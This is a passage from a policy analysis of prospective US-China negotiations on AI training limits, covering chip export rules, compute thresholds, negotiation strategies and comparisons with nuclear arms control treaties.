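| Military AI | Humans involved in major military decisions | AI always under human control | Not as a principle, but inspections could |
| Open-weight models | Keep dangerous models from non-state actors | Offer Chinese models to other countries | Perhaps, for the most capable models |
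| Incident reporting | A shared channel | A shared channel | No |
| Tariffs and critical minerals | More farm exports; secure mineral supplies | Lower tariffs; a stable truce | Probably not, but a quarrel could end the talks |
| Taiwan | No support for independence | American restraint | Yes, if either leader includes it |

Incident reporting and human control are the easy items to agree on, because the presidents have already agreed on them in some form. Officials might agree on a little more. Bessent said in early November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

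Open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download, are a harder case. In May Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) argues that both governments share this interest, because a group that used AI to develop a biological weapon would endanger both countries. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is also courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China might accept a ban on publishing the most dangerous models while its own best models were below the ban's threshold, but it would probably object once they crossed it.

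Tariff cuts could make a deal more attractive. The two governments have a framework for lowering duties on about $30 billion of goods, and Trump wants China to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thought farm trade would be much easier to settle than AI or chips, and that a deal would help Trump after Republican losses in farming states. But these arrangements are temporary. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If an AI limit depended on the truce, a dispute over soybeans or gallium could end the limit too.

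Taiwan would be the most dangerous item to include. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump at Shenzhen that the American side should "do the right thing", and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Any larger American concession would alarm Congress and allies in Asia. Leaving Taiwan out would not entirely solve the problem, because a register of new AI chips would need TSMC's cooperation, and Beijing would object to any text that treated Taiwan's government as a party.

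### Chips as a bargaining item

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one site or across linked sites. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers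 there might pass them on.

At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would need a little over four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit in the imagined sentence for Trump and Xi to sign. They would reach MIRI's stricter limit of 10²⁴ in about 16 days. So the United States has already imposed a rough limit on Chinese training runs in foreign data centres, without asking China. A company could get around this limit by renting from several unlinked sites, and it doesn't cover chips already in China.

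Beijing reacted the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Neither ministry made the AI dialogue depend on the rule, though The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested the dispute might affect the talks.

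Trump has some room to bargain over chips. His officials review licence applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains, so he could loosen the controls without Congress. After Shenzhen he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but KJZZ reported that he also saw a drawback to selling none, that China would then make its own. The best chip China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them, so an offer of more chips would be worth little to Beijing unless it included better ones.

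Trading better chips for a training limit is awkward, because a country would need those same chips to break the limit. The more chips Washington sold, the less warning it would have of a violation.

Beijing could fairly reply that a limit on the size of training runs would leave China behind unless it also got more chips. Under the same limit, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete about 30 of the largest permitted runs in a year, while a company with 10,000 could complete three. The larger company could also serve ten times as many customers. The limit and chip supply are therefore connected in substance, much as missile cuts and missile defence were, and not just as a bargaining tactic.

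A smaller exchange might be possible, in which China could buy better chips if it installed them only in declared data centres that both governments could monitor. Negotiating this would take engineers as well as export lawyers. Beijing might still refuse, since its regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible tracking features in an earlier chip.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would rather keep chips out of the AI talks. He told AFP in May that discussing them in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", TAG24 reported. This is good advice if the aim is an early agreement on safety, and it resembles the Politburo's decision in 1987 to treat intermediate-range missiles separately. But Chinese diplomats used much of the 2024 meeting to complain about chip controls. The governments also held their first AI dialogue of 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according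 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On the American side, the same people handle both subjects. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, leads the AI talks. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release, according to the announcement by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

### Three ways to negotiate a limit

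Trump and Xi could try to settle everything in the first table at one meeting, with no part taking effect unless all of it did. They could instead leave experts to negotiate a training limit and nothing else. Or they could sign a one-page framework with a range for the limit, a deadline for the full text and the names of the delegations that would write it, while other officials dealt with chips and tariffs. The entries below are judgements.

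| Test | All-or-nothing bargain | Experts alone | Leaders' framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking issues | Chips or Taiwan would probably stop it | No outside issue to stop it, but little to offer for a low ceiling | Works if the leaders keep chips and Taiwan out |
| Verification | Leaders would agree before anyone knew how to check the terms | Experts could choose a limit they can check | Experts could adjust the number within the range |
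| Delivery at home | Chip sales could start before Congress voted on the limit | The White House could disown the result | Trump would be publicly committed, but Congress would still have to act |
| Private developers | Would hear the terms afterwards | Could advise, and lobby for a high ceiling | Could advise, with less time to delay |
| Other countries | Allies would object to surprises | Officials could consult them throughout | Officials could consult them before the text was final |

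Experts negotiating alone would have trouble agreeing on a ceiling that changed anything. The American government regards its technological lead as protection. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. A low ceiling would stop American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up, so the experts would probably settle on a ceiling high enough to restrict neither side, or on a duty to tell each other about very large training runs. Notification would still be useful, because it would give both governments practice in defining a training run and some idea of who was carrying them out.

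A framework set by the leaders could go further than one negotiated by their delegations, because presidents can make concessions that delegations cannot. Obama and Medvedev agreed on such a framework in 2009, but their experts were already at work and had an older treaty to copy from. American and Chinese officials have no shared definition of a training run. If Trump and Xi agreed on a numerical limit in Miami, their situation would be closer to that of Ford and Brezhnev at Vladivostok, who agreed on totals without settling which weapons they covered. A sensible order would be several months of technical talks, then agreement on a range such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, then a deadline of perhaps a year to finish the text.

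None of these approaches would produce strong verification straight away. Most of the technical tools are still a few years from being reliable, so an early limit would need people inside data centres to check compliance. Experts could respond by starting with declarations and a high threshold, but leaders who had promised a low threshold as part of a bigger bargain could not change it without reopening the rest of the deal.

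The November midterm elections may have changed what Trump can deliver. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought shifting politics in Washington could test the détente with China. Republican losses probably make a training limit easier to pass and a concession on chips harder. Later that month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported. Midterm voters in both parties showed opposition to unlimited growth in data centres, according to KJZZ. This is weak evidence of support for a limit, since Ansari is one member and much of the local anger is about noise and pollution. There is more evidence of suspicion over chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes increased scrutiny from both parties, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*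 (2026) mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress.

An all-or-nothing bargain would suffer most from this. Trump could license better chips within weeks, but he would probably need a new law to cap what American companies train, and a treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Beijing would press for its chips as soon as the leaders agreed, and Congress would see a president giving up the popular part of his China policy before getting anything for it. Chinese officials also have reason to wonder how long an American promise would last. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration had published less than two years earlier and that nobody ever enforced.

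Other countries would matter more than they did in most nuclear talks. Companies can rent computing power almost anywhere, so a limit that applied only in the United States and China would move the largest runs elsewhere. Washington has leverage over many of the possible hosts as long as they depend on American chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard. Trump, talking about jobs and investment at home, said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Fewer foreign sites would also make a limit easier to check.

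The all-or-nothing bargain would very probably fail. Experts working alone could plausibly agree on notification within a year or two, but they seem unlikely to agree on a meaningful ceiling. A leaders' framework has the best chance of producing a ceiling, though the odds of it doing so before Trump leaves office are still well below even. Kyle Chan of Brookings is more pessimistic. He told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

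### Who wants leaders to try?

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for early action in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An open letter of the same year, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for leaders to act soon. The case for haste is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, and that governments have the same worry about each other.

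Companies rarely ask for limits on their own main product, and their support would make a law easier to pass. But that support should not settle the matter, because a limit could also protect today's largest developers from newer competitors, and the industry is divided. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Some supporters are counting on the two presidents personally. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that Trump and Xi are the people best placed to negotiate and police a deal, because each recognises the other as an equal in power. It presents Reykjavik as the great missed opportunity. But the parts of Reykjavik that survived were mostly ones that experts had prepared, while the agreement on abolition, which depended most on the leaders' personal relationship, was never carried out.

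The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, wants the governments to hold talks without signing an agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* relies on two precedents. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, and the United States and Britain built their navies around it until Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that in both cases the countries that complied were worse off. It would use the AI talks for crisis communication and voluntary norms, on the model of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

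The biological weapons example is a serious warning, because AI work is also easy to hide and useful for peaceful purposes. But that convention had no inspections, so it is better evidence of the danger of unverified bans than of limits in general. The naval treaty held for more than a decade, during which its members avoided an expensive race in battleships. The hotline does not fit R Street's argument neatly either, because Washington and Moscow agreed to it in June 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August.

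Chris McGuire doubts that there is much more to agree on. He set out his approach before the Beijing summit in an article subtitled "Targeted Dialogue, Maximum Pressure". According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's summary, he thinks Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, and much less about terrorists or criminals using dangerous models. The institute concludes that the two governments are negotiating about different problems. Still, different priorities often make a trade possible. If Washington cared most about safeguards and Beijing about access to technology, each could give the other something it wanted. But the technology China wants most would also make the safeguards harder to enforce.

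Beijing has shown no interest in slowing down. TAG24 reported that China's foreign ministry says the two countries should "promote the development and governance of AI", which puts development first. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports Trump's claim in September that Beijing also wanted to leave AI where it was. That is consistent with the ministry's statement, but it is only his account. A country that is trying to catch up will naturally suspect that a pause proposed by the country ahead is meant to keep it behind.

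In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks might be possible.

### How far does the arms control record apply?

Among nuclear treaties, New START took about a year from the first talks to signature, SALT I took two and a half, and START I took nine. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, which is near the middle of the published estimates. A ceiling on computing set on the first day of talks would then be three times too loose by the signing at New START's pace, about 16 times too loose at SALT I's, and nearly 20,000 times too loose at START I's.

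Governments have sometimes moved much faster. Harriman finished the test ban in ten days and Bush prepared his 1991 initiatives in three weeks, because neither man needed to negotiate inspections. A quick first step on AI would likewise have to be one that is easy to monitor from abroad or that each side would take regardless of what the other did. Notification of large training runs comes close, because a false declaration would do the other side little harm, far less than a secret breach of a strict ceiling could do.

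According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, another difference is that governments could count nuclear arsenals but cannot count AI capabilities. This overstates the contrast, because the launcher counts in SALT were also a poor guide to the threat, just as counts of chips and FLOP are. R Street says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but computing power is a rough one, at least at sites that governments know about. The comparison fails for hidden sites, because a computer cluster can be far smaller than a missile field and still matter.

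A larger difference is that Reagan and Gorbachev could order their armed forces to destroy missiles, while most advanced AI belongs to companies. These companies have customers, shareholders and lawyers, and they use the same chips for ordinary business. A treaty can still cover private companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has done since the 1990s by sending international inspectors to commercial chemical plants. But that convention lets the plants continue their normal work, while a low training limit would stop AI companies from making the product they most want to sell.

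The gap between the United States and China could also make a package harder to agree on. The Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan three-fifths of the British and American battleship tonnage, and Japanese resentment of that ratio helped end the treaty. China has refused to join nuclear talks while its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. These cases suggest that a weaker country will resist a limit that locks in its inferiority. An equal ceiling on AI training would instead take away part of the American lead, so Washington would have more reason to resist.

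The size of the American lead depends on the measure. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy cites Stanford researchers who concluded this year that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. American companies have released much stronger models since. In chips, Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind". SALT became possible when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles. If the same holds for AI, an agreement would be easier once the United States and China were closer in both models and chips.

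The institute also asks whether AI talks might turn out like the long discussions of rules for cyberspace, which gave governments a shared vocabulary but few constraints. So far AI looks more like cyberspace, because Washington and Beijing have agreed on phrases about human control and a channel for incidents, and private companies own most of the systems. AI could turn out differently because training a leading model still takes a great many specialised chips, whereas a small team can attack a network with ordinary computers.

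Those chips also give Washington an option it never had with Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union did not depend on American companies to build them. As long as China needs American technology, the United States can slow Chinese training without a treaty, so it has less reason to make concessions to get one. Export controls also push China to build its own supply. If China succeeds, Washington may want an agreement more than it does now, but it will no longer be able to offer chips in exchange.
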